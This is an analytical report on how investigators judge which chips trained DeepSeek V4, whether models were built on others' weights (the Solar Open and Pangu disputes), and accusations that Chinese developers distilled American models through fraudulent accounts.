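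The Commerce Department runs the export controls, and a low estimate of Huawei's chip supply suggests that they work. Nvidia has the opposite interest, because a strong Huawei supports its argument that the controls only cost American companies sales. A large stockpile would support CSIS's warning that other companies could act as intermediaries for Huawei. Huawei also benefits from high estimates, because it wants customers to believe it can deliver.

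None of these estimates rules out the possibility that V4 was trained on Huawei chips. V4 Pro's pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. A 910C has a theoretical peak of roughly 780 trillion operations a second, so about 5,400 of them could have done this in two and a half months at 35% utilisation. That is under 3% of even the Commerce Department's figure. Getting thousands of Huawei chips to work together reliably is a bigger obstacle than obtaining them.

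### Shipping records and smuggling cases

Customs records can show that restricted chips reached a country, but they seldom identify the final user. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, repeats an Epoch AI estimate that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025. Chinese companies can rent chips in data centres abroad, so an analyst estimating how many were smuggled out has to subtract those still in Malaysia. Suppose Malaysian data centres held 200,000 of the chips, give or take 30,000. Between 45,000 and 105,000 would then be missing, so a 15% error in the count would become a 40% error in the estimate of missing chips.

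Court records are usually more reliable because prosecutors have to produce evidence. In October 2025, a Houston company called Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s that they had exported or tried to export illegally. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. The case shows that smugglers handled enough chips for a frontier training run, but it doesn't show that any reached DeepSeek.

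The allegations about DeepSeek itself are less well supported. According to Asia Times, an unnamed State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to get H100s through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Unnamed sources later told The Information that smugglers had installed Blackwell chips in data centres abroad, waited for inspectors to approve them, then dismantled the servers and shipped them to China. Nvidia called the scheme "farfetched" and said it had seen nothing to substantiate it. Nvidia would face awkward questions if the story were true, so its denial is weak evidence too.

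### Counting chips from outside a building

Satellite images show a data centre's size, its electrical substation and the cooling equipment on its roof. Infrared images can show whether the site is giving off heat. Analysts turn these clues into a chip count through the power supply:

number of chips = power capacity × share in use ÷ (overhead × power per chip)

Overhead is the site's total power use divided by what the computers alone use. Power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the server and network. Suppose the substation can supply 50 megawatts and the site holds Blackwell chips.

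| | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of capacity in use | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Overhead | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Power per chip | 2.0 kW | 1.8 kW | 1.4 kW |
| Number of chips | 10,700 | 17,100 | 26,800 |

The highest estimate is two and a half times the lowest, although every assumption is reasonable. The 1.4 kilowatts in the last column would be more typical of Nvidia's older Hopper chips, so an analyst who doesn't know the type of chip can't count them accurately. The cooling equipment provides a second estimate, since nearly all the electricity turns into heat. But operators install spare coolers, and a half-empty building can look the same from above as a full one.

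A single training run may also be too small to find. Estimates put V4 Pro's pre-training at about 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips, which would draw roughly 5 or 6 megawatts under mid-range assumptions. They would fit in one hall of a large data centre used mostly for other work.

### Clues in code and answers

The number format of the weights is a poor clue to which chips trained a model. V4 stores most of its weights as 4-bit numbers, which Blackwell chips can multiply directly and Hopper chips cannot. But the format saves memory on any chip, and DeepSeek wrote that its mix of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers ran no faster than plain 8-bit on existing hardware. LMSYS (2026), which develops free software for running models, listed Hopper, Blackwell, AMD and other processors as able to run V4.

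DeepSeek's account of its software is more informative. *DeepSeek-V4* describes how the company made the backward pass, the step that calculates how to adjust the weights, produce identical results every time, partly by giving each "SM" its own temporary storage. SM stands for streaming multiprocessor, Nvidia's name for a processor core. The backward pass happens only in training, so DeepSeek evidently built training software for Nvidia chips. That doesn't show which Nvidia chips it used, or whether it used only Nvidia chips to train the model.

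*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that DeepSeek released Huawei versions of several of its software libraries on 30 September 2026. That was five months after V4, but the company could have been using private versions for much longer.

Researchers can sometimes identify hardware from a model's answers, because chips round numbers as they add them, and different chips add in different orders. For instance, a calculator that keeps only three significant digits would add 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right and get 1,000, rounding 1,004 down each time. If it added the two fours first, it would get 1,008 and round up to 1,010. Billions of such differences leave slight traces in a model's output.

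*Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) used these traces to tell types of Nvidia chip apart with 83.9% to 100% accuracy, given full access to the model. Without that access, the best results were about three times as good as guessing. The method in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) needs only text replies, but the tester has to know which model is answering. Both methods identify the chips that run a model, so they could catch a host that lies about its servers but could not show where the weights came from.

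### Starting values as a fingerprint

In November 2026, Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published a method that examines training more directly. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* looks for traces of the random values that a model's weights had before training.

A computer generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed. The chip divides the job among many threads, which run in parallel, and each thread has its own fixed sequence of numbers. With three threads, A, B and C, the weights come out in the order A1, B1, C1, A2, B2, C2. With four threads, the order is A1, B1, C1, D1, A2, B2. The number of threads depends on how many cores the chip has, so the same seed produces a different arrangement on a chip with a different number of cores.

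| Chip | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper H100 SXM, H200 or H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| Blackwell B200 or B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| Blackwell GB200 or GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

Training changes most weights a great deal but hardly changes others, such as those for words that never appeared in the training data. Even the weights that change a great deal keep a faint resemblance to their starting values. *SeedPrints*, which presents a separate method for tracing a model's origins, also found that biases from a model's random start persist.

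DePue's group tried about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and arrangements and picked the one that best matched each model's weights. It then tested that combination on weights it had left out of the search. With that many attempts, luck alone should produce a best match about 8 standard deviations above average. The strongest matches for the six models the group linked to Blackwell were above average by 49 to 1,385 standard deviations, too far to be plausibly explained by luck. V4-Flash matched the B200 or B300, and V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300.

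The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. With only 24 cases, its error rate could still be as high as about 12%, at 95% confidence. It matched DeepSeek-V3 and the latest models it could analyze from Alibaba and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, to Hopper rather than Blackwell.

An AMD chip, the MI300X, can produce the same arrangements if its owner switches off some of its cores. Owen says the group ruled this out for V4-Flash by comparing values computed on both makers' chips. The chips gave slightly different results for 377 of these values, and the published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The test was inconclusive for V4-Pro, though using AMD chips would have meant setting up a whole cluster in an unusual way. AMD's chip also requires an American licence, so V4-Pro would have depended on restricted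 hardware in either case.

The biggest limitation is that the fingerprint shows which chip generated the starting weights, not which chips did the months of training that followed. Generating the weights takes very little time, and a developer normally does it on the same cluster as the training, but could move the model elsewhere to train it. Unemployment Labs acknowledges this in its summary, yet its first finding is that the six models "read as Blackwell-trained". The evidence also cannot show where the chips were, and DeepSeek could have rented them abroad, possibly without breaking American law.

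DePue used to work at OpenAI, which is a reason for some caution. But the weights are public and anyone can rent a Blackwell chip, so DeepSeek or a sympathetic researcher could repeat the analysis and publish any mistakes they found.

### Which chips trained DeepSeek V4

The first reports of trouble with Huawei's chips came before V4. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing three people, that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips for its next model, R2. According to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025), the sources said training ran into persistent technical problems, so DeepSeek switched to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) is based on the same report, so it isn't independent confirmation. The account is plausible, but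 DeepSeek had another eight months to fix the problems before it released V4.

In February 2026 an unnamed senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model, almost certainly V4, on Blackwell chips. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reported that the official thought the chips were in Inner Mongolia but would not say how the government knew. Virginia Business reported that the official also said DeepSeek might remove technical signs of American chips and planned to claim publicly that it had used Huawei's.

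The official was right about Blackwell, at least for the starting weights. The claim came two months before anyone outside DeepSeek could download V4, so the match is more impressive than an accusation made afterwards. The official's other two predictions were less accurate. If DeepSeek tried to remove the signs, it missed the ones in the weights, and it did not claim to have trained V4 on Huawei chips. The official is still the only source for the location in Inner Mongolia.

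Hours after the release, Huawei said its chips had done part of V4-Flash's training, Baptista reported for Reuters. DeepSeek said only that it had tested one technique, for moving data between chips while they calculate, on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. It reported that the technique made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast, and it published the version for Nvidia chips. A test of inference speed is not evidence of which chips trained V4.

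Some news coverage blurred the difference. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend chips to train V4. eHangzhou, a website run by DeepSeek's home city, based the headline *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026) on the joint test. The South China Morning Post was more careful, reporting that Huawei had fully adapted its systems for V4 inference and that leading Chinese models still relied on American chips for training.

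In June, Feng reported that a DeepSeek model had been refined on Huawei chips. That model was V4-Pro, which a Huawei-led team said it had post-trained on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The team did not publish benchmark results or the length of the run. The claim is at least physically possible, because adjusting every weight usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 26 terabytes for this model, and 1,000 of these chips have 128 terabytes. But anyone could download V4-Pro by then, so the team's work is not evidence of which chips DeepSeek had used to make it.

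DeepSeek has not said that it pre-trained V4 on Huawei chips, which is useful evidence that it didn't, because a company that had managed this would have had good reason to announce it. Suppose a reader starts with a 30% chance that DeepSeek did, and assumes it would have announced this 80% of the time if it were true and falsely claimed it 2% of the time if it were not. The silence should then lower the reader's estimate to about 8%. Another Chinese company, Meituan, does say that it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on specialised AI chips, and Unemployment Labs found no Nvidia fingerprint in the weights.

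DeepSeek's plans also suggest that it did not pre-train V4 on Huawei chips. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. In November, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) described V5 as potentially extending the partnership from inference to full training. Full training would hardly be a new step if DeepSeek had already pre-trained V4 on Huawei chips.

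DeepSeek therefore probably pre-trained both V4 models mainly on Nvidia chips, and probably on Blackwells. The evidence is stronger for V4-Flash, because Unemployment Labs confirmed the match on a physical Blackwell chip and excluded AMD. Huawei's statement could still be true. Its chips already do inference well, and reinforcement learning is mostly inference, so they could have helped with that stage of V4-Flash's training. The public evidence doesn't show whether DeepSeek or anyone else broke American law.

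### What would settle the dispute

DeepSeek could prove which chips it used if it had kept the right records. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in 2023 that developers commit to a random seed before training and keep evidence that lets a verifier check how they produced the weights. During training, a developer would save a copy of the model at intervals and publish a hash of each one, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Publishing the hashes would prevent the developer from later inventing a different training history.

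To identify the type of chip, an inspector could load one of these copies, feed in the data that came next, and run a few steps of training on a Blackwell, a Hopper and an Ascend chip. DeepSeek designed V4's training software to produce exactly the same numbers each time, so the chip that reproduced the next saved copy would very probably be the type DeepSeek had used. Closely related chips might give identical results, and the inspector would have to check stretches from throughout the run in case DeepSeek had switched hardware. Chips that sign a record of their work would make this easier.

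An inspector who visited the data centre could count the chips and compare their serial numbers with sales records, but would learn only what was there that day. Location records could help show where the chips were at other times. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States must prove where their rented Nvidia chips are, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Such records could show that a cluster stayed in Malaysia, but an investigator would still need the customer's logs to learn which model it trained. Smugglers who own their chips are also unlikely to opt in to the checks.

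DeepSeek has good reasons to refuse all of this. Emirates 24/7's *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips* reported that the company had acknowledged using Nvidia chips but had not said whether export bans covered them. If the bans did, the records could expose DeepSeek and its suppliers to American penalties. Even if DeepSeek had rented the chips legally abroad, publicity might persuade Washington to close that route. It would also be unwelcome in Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to use domestic chips. The records would also show competitors DeepSeek's training data and methods. A confidential inspection would protect that information, but DeepSeek would have to find an inspector that both governments trusted.

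## Testing whether a model was built on another's weights

The random starting values that Unemployment Labs used to identify chips can also show whether two models share an ancestor. A developer who builds on another company's weights inherits that company's starting values and everything its training added. Further training changes the weights but rarely rearranges them.

The arrangement matters because each layer of a language model contains thousands of units that respond to different patterns in the text. Their order is arbitrary, since training starts from random values. If unit 500 in one model responds to dates, an independently trained model may have a similar unit, but there is no reason for it to be number 500. In a copy that someone has fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose), it will almost always still be number 500.

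Similar answers are much weaker evidence of shared weights. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, compared how several models predicted the next token. Meta built CodeLlama from Llama 2, but trained the first Llama and Llama 2 from separate random weights. Yet the first Llama's predictions were closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama's were.

### An exact test for shared weights

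Zhu and colleagues' test uses the null hypothesis that the two models had independent random starts. A null hypothesis is an assumption that the tester tries to disprove. Models count as independent even if they learned from the same data or one learned from the other's answers, since neither gives them shared weights.

The tester makes many copies of the first model, shuffling the units in each layer and moving their connections with them. Each copy gives the same answers as the original. With ordinary training methods, the developer was just as likely to end up with any of these copies, because the random starting weights could have put the units in any order. The tester then measures how closely the original and each copy resemble the second model, weight by weight. If the models are independent, the original is no more likely than any copy to be the closest match.

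p = (1 + number of copies at least as similar as the original) ÷ (1 + number of copies)

The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. If none of 99 copies is as similar as the original, the p-value is exactly 1 in 100, whatever data the developers used.

Getting a much smaller p-value this way would take a huge number of copies, so the researchers found a shortcut. They pair each unit in one model with its best match in the other and check whether the pairs follow the original numbering. If the models are independent, the pairs come out in random order, and statisticians know how often a random order looks orderly. A layer of Llama 2's smallest version has 11,008 units, so a convincing match almost never happens by chance.

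Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the first Llama's design. They correctly identified all 69 related pairs, and many of the p-values were too small to store in a computer's usual number format. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens since Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derived from Llama 2.

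They also trained two models with the same design and data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Four versions of the test, each run at four stages of training, gave 16 p-values, the lowest of which was 0.027. If the 16 results were independent, at least one value that low would appear by chance about a third of the time, so the test did not falsely indicate shared weights in models that shared only their design and data.

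### Disguised copies

A developer who has copied a model can hide the copying from this test by shuffling the copy's units afterwards. Shuffling cannot make unrelated models appear related, because the guarantee against false accusations depends only on how the first developer trained its model.

Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that is hard to evade by disguising a model. In Llama and many similar models, each unit has two sets of incoming weights, and the model multiplies their results together. Anyone who moves a unit has to move both sets. The tester pairs up the two models' units using the first set, then again using the second. The two pairings agree if the models are related, however much someone has shuffled the units, and disagree if the models are independent.

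This version does not give an exact p-value, but its results for 141 pairs of independent models were spread out much as true p-values would be, and its results for related pairs were all close to zero. It still detected that a model was derived from Llama 2, whichever single layer the researchers replaced and retrained from scratch. It can also compare models of different sizes. Meta made the small Llama 3.2 models by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which of the larger model's layers Meta had used.

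### Using the order of the training data

Both of these tests require both models' weights, so they cannot show whether a closed service secretly runs a version of someone else's model. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, describe a test that does not need the suspect model's weights. A model memorizes text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. The original developer can therefore check whether the suspect model assigns higher probability to passages that came later in the developer's own training data. Developers normally shuffle their data, so an independent model should not show this pattern.

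The effect is tiny. Even when the researchers tested a model against its own training data, the correlation between a passage's position and its probability was only 0.001 to 0.1. The standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1 ÷ √n, where n is the number of passages. With 10,000 passages, a correlation of 0.01 would be only one standard error from zero, too small to distinguish from chance, but with a million it would be ten standard errors from zero.

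Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models that other people had fine-tuned from the open Pythia and OLMo models. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six. Four of the exceptions were among the smallest models tested, and three of those escaped detection but had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The method also revealed an error in one Pythia model's documentation, which listed the wrong version of the training data.

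The test works even if a service returns only text, because the tester can estimate the probabilities from its replies. But it requires the order of the training data, which most developers keep secret. This is a problem when the accuser has a stake in the result, because a dishonest accuser could sort its passages by the probability the suspect model assigns them and claim that this was the training order. Outsiders should give the result much more weight if the accuser published a hash of the order before the suspect model came out. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that an accuser who does not want to reveal all its data could disclose the order of a harmless part, such as the Wikipedia articles.

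### Newer fingerprints and false alarms

Two methods from 2026 make it easier to check open-weight models. One of them, described in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), is a free tool that samples a small fraction of a model's weights, always from the same positions, and compares them with samples from 37 well-known base models. In a trial on 13 models with documented parents, the tool identified every parent correctly and made no false matches in 107 comparisons with wrong parents.

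That is a good result, but zero errors in 107 comparisons is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Even a rate of 1% would be serious for a tool that compares each suspect model with 37 candidates, since an unrelated model would falsely match at least one of them about 31% of the time. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed copy, so they set a high threshold and have the tool withhold judgement in doubtful cases. As a result, it misses some real relationships. For example, it found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, which its developer had openly built by stacking layers from a smaller model.

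Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, multiply the weights leading into a layer's units by the weights leading out of them. Shuffling the units doesn't change the product. All trained models of this general design develop a similar pattern in the product, so they subtract that pattern and compare what remains in each model. Among small language models, every derived model scored at least 0.855 and every independent one at most 0.004. Models that had only learned from another model's answers scored about 0.002.

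Their results for Llama 2 show that further training can greatly weaken the signal. Two lightly fine-tuned versions scored above 0.99, while CodeLlama scored only 0.336. That was still far above the seven unrelated models, which all scored 0.0004 or less. But a determined copier may be able to hide the copying. In an experiment on a small network, Thakur and Khoury lowered a copy's score to the level of unrelated models with only a 1.5% loss in performance.

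### The accusation against Solar Open 100B

A dispute in South Korea in January 2026 shows what can happen when someone reports a similarity score without checking what unrelated models score. The government was funding five teams to develop Korean AI models from scratch and was about to eliminate one. On 30 December the start-up Upstage presented its entry, Solar Open 100B. Two days later Ko Suk-hyun, head of another Korean start-up, Sionic AI, accused Upstage of building it from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by China's Zhipu. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*, Ko said it was regrettable that a suspected copy had entered a taxpayer-funded project.

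Ko's main evidence was the layer-normalisation weights, which scale the signals passing through each layer. KoreaTechDesk reported that Ko had found a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models. Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers, a and b, point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = sum of (a × b) ÷ √(sum of a² × sum of b²)

However, layer-normalisation weights normally start at 1 and stay positive, so almost any two sets of them point in roughly the same direction. For example, if a layer has only three such weights, one model might have 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and an unrelated model 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1. The products of the corresponding weights add up to 3.00, and the squares add up to 3.08 for the first model and 3.06 for the second, so the cosine similarity is 3.00 ÷ √(3.08 × 3.06), or 0.98.

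Correlation uses the same formula after subtracting each model's average from its weights. Both averages are 1.0, which leaves −0.2, 0 and 0.2 for the first model and 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1 for the second. The products are now −0.02, 0 and 0.02, which add up to zero, so the correlation is zero. A lightly fine-tuned copy of the first model, with weights of 0.81, 0.99 and 1.20, would score 1.00 on both measures.

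*Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, a reanalysis published by Ko's own company, Sionic AI, applied both formulas to the real models. It added two controls: INTELLECT-3, a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's unrelated Phi-3.5-MoE.

| Models compared | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | Derived | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Phi-3.5-MoE | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
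| Solar Open and Phi-3.5-MoE | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |

Microsoft's model had a higher cosine similarity to GLM than Solar Open did. If Ko had made that comparison before posting, it would have refuted the accusation without the second formula. Solar's layers also resembled GLM's other layers (0.94) almost as much as the matching ones (0.95), whereas a copy's layers should resemble their counterparts most. The correlation of 0.01 is what chance would produce, since the correlation between two unrelated layers with 4,096 weights each typically differs from zero by about 0.016.

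The day after the accusation, before the reanalysis came out, Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) to about 70 people from industry and government, while roughly 2,000 more watched online. Kim correctly explained why the cosine similarity was high, but some of the other arguments were weaker. According to Digital Today, Kim argued that because the disputed weights make up about 0.0004% of Solar Open, the other 99.9996% is completely different. But the percentage shows only that Ko had not compared the rest. Kim also said that just 41% of the entries in Solar's vocabulary appear in GLM's, but a developer can give a copied model a new vocabulary.

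Sionic AI acknowledged that these weights are too small a part of the model to settle the question. INTELLECT-3 had changed very little from GLM, so its correlation of 1.00 is a poor guide to what a heavily retrained copy would score. Someone who copied a model could also reset these weights. The reanalysis therefore removed the evidence for copying but did not prove that Upstage had started from scratch.

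The checkpoints are better evidence of whether the model had a random start. A model that did produces gibberish at first and improves gradually, while one built on GLM would write well from the beginning. According to Newsspace (2026), the science ministry said it would accept a model as made from scratch if its weights had a random start and someone had verified the complete logs and checkpoints. People at a briefing can see such records but can hardly audit them. Because both models are open-weight, outsiders can also use the disguise-resistant test by Zhu and colleagues to compare the much larger part of the weights that Ko left out.

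Ko then shifted to a different claim, that Upstage had reused most of GLM's training code without credit. Kim replied that this was impossible because major developers do not publish their training code. Upstage had used some open-source code for running the model, and it corrected the licence notice. Even if Ko had been right about the code, Solar Open could still have been trained from random weights. Ko apologised on 3 January, saying he had posted before cross-checking the analysis because he wanted to alert the public quickly, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

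Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* that in August the government kept Upstage among the last three teams. The decision adds little to the evidence about the weights, because the government also wants its project to succeed.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

A similar accusation against Huawei, from July 2025, is harder to dismiss. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) alleges that Huawei made its Pangu Pro MoE model by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. In upcycling, a developer copies parts of a conventional model to form the experts of a larger one, then continues training. The paper lists six names but no employer, only a group called the Honest AGI Community with an Outlook email address. Bin Adil and Aamir describe the group as anonymous.

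Each layer of a model has four grids of attention weights, which control how the model relates words to one another. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each grid, which gave them four curves per model, each with one value per layer. They then correlated Pangu's curves with Qwen's. The correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

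Huawei denied that it had built Pangu on another company's model. It had a lot to lose because it had presented Pangu as a showcase for training on its own Ascend chips, so its denial is weak evidence. An accusation from people whose interests nobody can examine is also weak evidence.

The accusation came with controls, but they leave room for doubt. Correlation corrects for a shared average but not for a shared trend across layers. If the standard deviations in one model's first four layers were 1, 2, 3 and 4, and those in an unrelated model were 10, 11, 13 and 14, the correlation would be 0.99 because both rise with depth. Models built in similar ways may well follow similar trends. Alibaba trained many of its Qwen models separately, yet scores within that family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, and Pangu's 0.927 is just above that range.

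A later test supports this criticism. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, found that the method could not reliably distinguish models with independent origins from separately trained models in the same series. The two groups' scores overlapped heavily around 0.92, though this may not correspond exactly to Pangu's 0.927 because the scores had been rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The method did identify fine-tuned copies, which scored at least 0.999.

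Pangu's lower score does not rule out copying, however. Those copies had received relatively little further training, whereas Huawei says it trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, which could plausibly lower a copy's score to 0.927. The most useful control would be a model that was openly upcycled and then trained for trillions of tokens. The paper's closest example is Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba made from a much smaller Qwen model and whose curves stayed similar to its parent's. One example can't show how often copies score above 0.9 after so much training, or how often independent models do.

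The accusers' online repository has since disappeared, and Bin Adil and Aamir complain that no neutral party could rerun the numbers during the dispute. But Huawei and Alibaba have both published their models' weights, and the calculation takes only a few lines of code. How to interpret a score of 0.927 remains unsettled. It justifies suspicion, but it is not enough to conclude that Huawei copied Qwen.

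The disguise-resistant test would be more informative, because experts copied from Qwen should contain units that match Qwen's. Unemployment Labs' method could also help. If Pangu's weights carried traces of a random start on an Nvidia chip, Huawei would struggle to explain them. Huawei could answer the accusation most directly by letting an independent inspector examine checkpoints from the first days of Pangu's training.

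## Testing whether a model learned from another's answers

A model distilled from Claude is trained on Claude's answers but contains none of its weights, so comparing weights won't reveal the distillation. Investigators have to look for traces of those answers in the records of the company that supplied them or in what the distilled model writes.

An accusation of distillation can include three claims: that a developer collected another model's answers, that it trained on them, and that its model is much better as a result. Server logs can show that someone at DeepSeek sent Claude thousands of requests, but not what DeepSeek did with the replies. Even if DeepSeek trained on them, other data might have improved its model almost as much. The political argument is mostly about this third claim, even though most of the public evidence is about collection.

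### What the American companies reported

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is the most detailed accusation by a company. It alleges that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the developer wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, safe replacements for politically sensitive questions |
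| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, programming, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and tool use |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three but accounts for only about 1% of the exchanges. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, request metadata and other technical records, and traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. It adds that unnamed industry partners saw some of the same activity.

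Anthropic's report gives the totals, the topics and one sample prompt, which Anthropic wrote to resemble the real ones. Anthropic said it was publishing the report to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but the report includes no logs, account records or answers. Publishing these could expose other customers' data and Anthropic's detection methods, though an independent auditor could examine them confidentially.

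The report also doesn't define an exchange. SWE-Bench Verified has 500 tasks, and a model may take 100 steps on each, so a single run could produce 50,000 exchanges if Anthropic counts every step. DeepSeek could therefore have reached 150,000 just by comparing Claude with its own models. That wouldn't explain the requests about politically sensitive questions, though, and 13 million exchanges are far more than MiniMax would have needed for ordinary testing.

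OpenAI and Google made similar accusations the same month. OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers, according to Just Security. The OpenAI and Google statements are public but less detailed than Anthropic's. In June Anthropic again gave totals and dates when it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of holding 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reported.

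The three American companies all gain from the accusation, but each has its own logs, and Chinese officials have mostly defended distillation instead of denying that it happened. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they called it a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, a US official told Reuters. Chinese developers therefore very likely collected answers on a large scale, though outsiders can't confirm the individual totals.

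### The joint advisory of September 2026

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models since late 2024. Defense One (2026) reported that the agencies put the total at billions of tokens.

The advisory lists which American models each company allegedly used. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the list for DeepSeek includes four versions of Claude, two of Gemini, five of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok 4. Moonshot's list has 18 models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.

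Readers can check these lists against release dates. According to CyberScoop, DeepSeek used the American models to make training data for "its R1 and R3 models". But xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, six months after R1 came out, so Grok 4 can't have helped train the original R1. DeepSeek also has no well-known model called R3, so CyberScoop may have garbled the advisory's account.

Outsiders can't inspect the evidence behind the lists. The agencies may have intelligence that the companies lack, but they may also have relied on the companies' logs. One prompting technique in the advisory closely matches one that Anthropic had described in February. If the agencies got the description from Anthropic, the advisory adds little independent support on that point.

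The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* highlights the advisory's statement that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out data acquired through distillation. That is true, since the figure covered only chip time, but buying the answers would have added little. If the 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's report averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would have cost at most about $7,500 at the $25 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged for Opus 4.6. Any large saving would have come from research that DeepSeek didn't have to do.

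### Chinese papers that describe the training

The clearest public evidence that Chinese developers trained their models on answers from American models comes from the developers' own publications. In November AsiaOne published Reuters' review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents.

The Shanghai Jiao Tong University team that trained a version of Qwen on o1's answers used another OpenAI model to translate them, which gave the team 10,750 examples in two languages. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers wrote that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create non-Chinese training material for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Meituan described having GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents, which helped them train a smaller model to write such plans.

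The researchers had little reason to falsely say they relied on American models, and anyone can read their papers. But these three papers describe research projects and smaller models, so they don't show what went into a flagship model such as DeepSeek V4. They also aren't a random sample of Chinese AI projects, so they can't show how many rely on answers from American models.

The government documents encourage companies to use distillation but don't tell them to distil American models. That fits the advisory's cautious claim, quoted in The Next Web, that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

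To find out what a flagship model was trained on, an investigator would need its training data or the company's internal messages. Toner recommended that the FBI and intelligence agencies look for emails and memos that set out plans for distillation.

### Models that name or resemble a rival

A model that mistakenly calls itself Claude or ChatGPT is only weak evidence of distillation, because the mistake is common, though users sometimes take it as proof. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named a developer other than their own, most often OpenAI. The 11 included models from France's Mistral and the American nonprofit AllenAI. *STEMMA* (2026) likewise found that models that misidentified their developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

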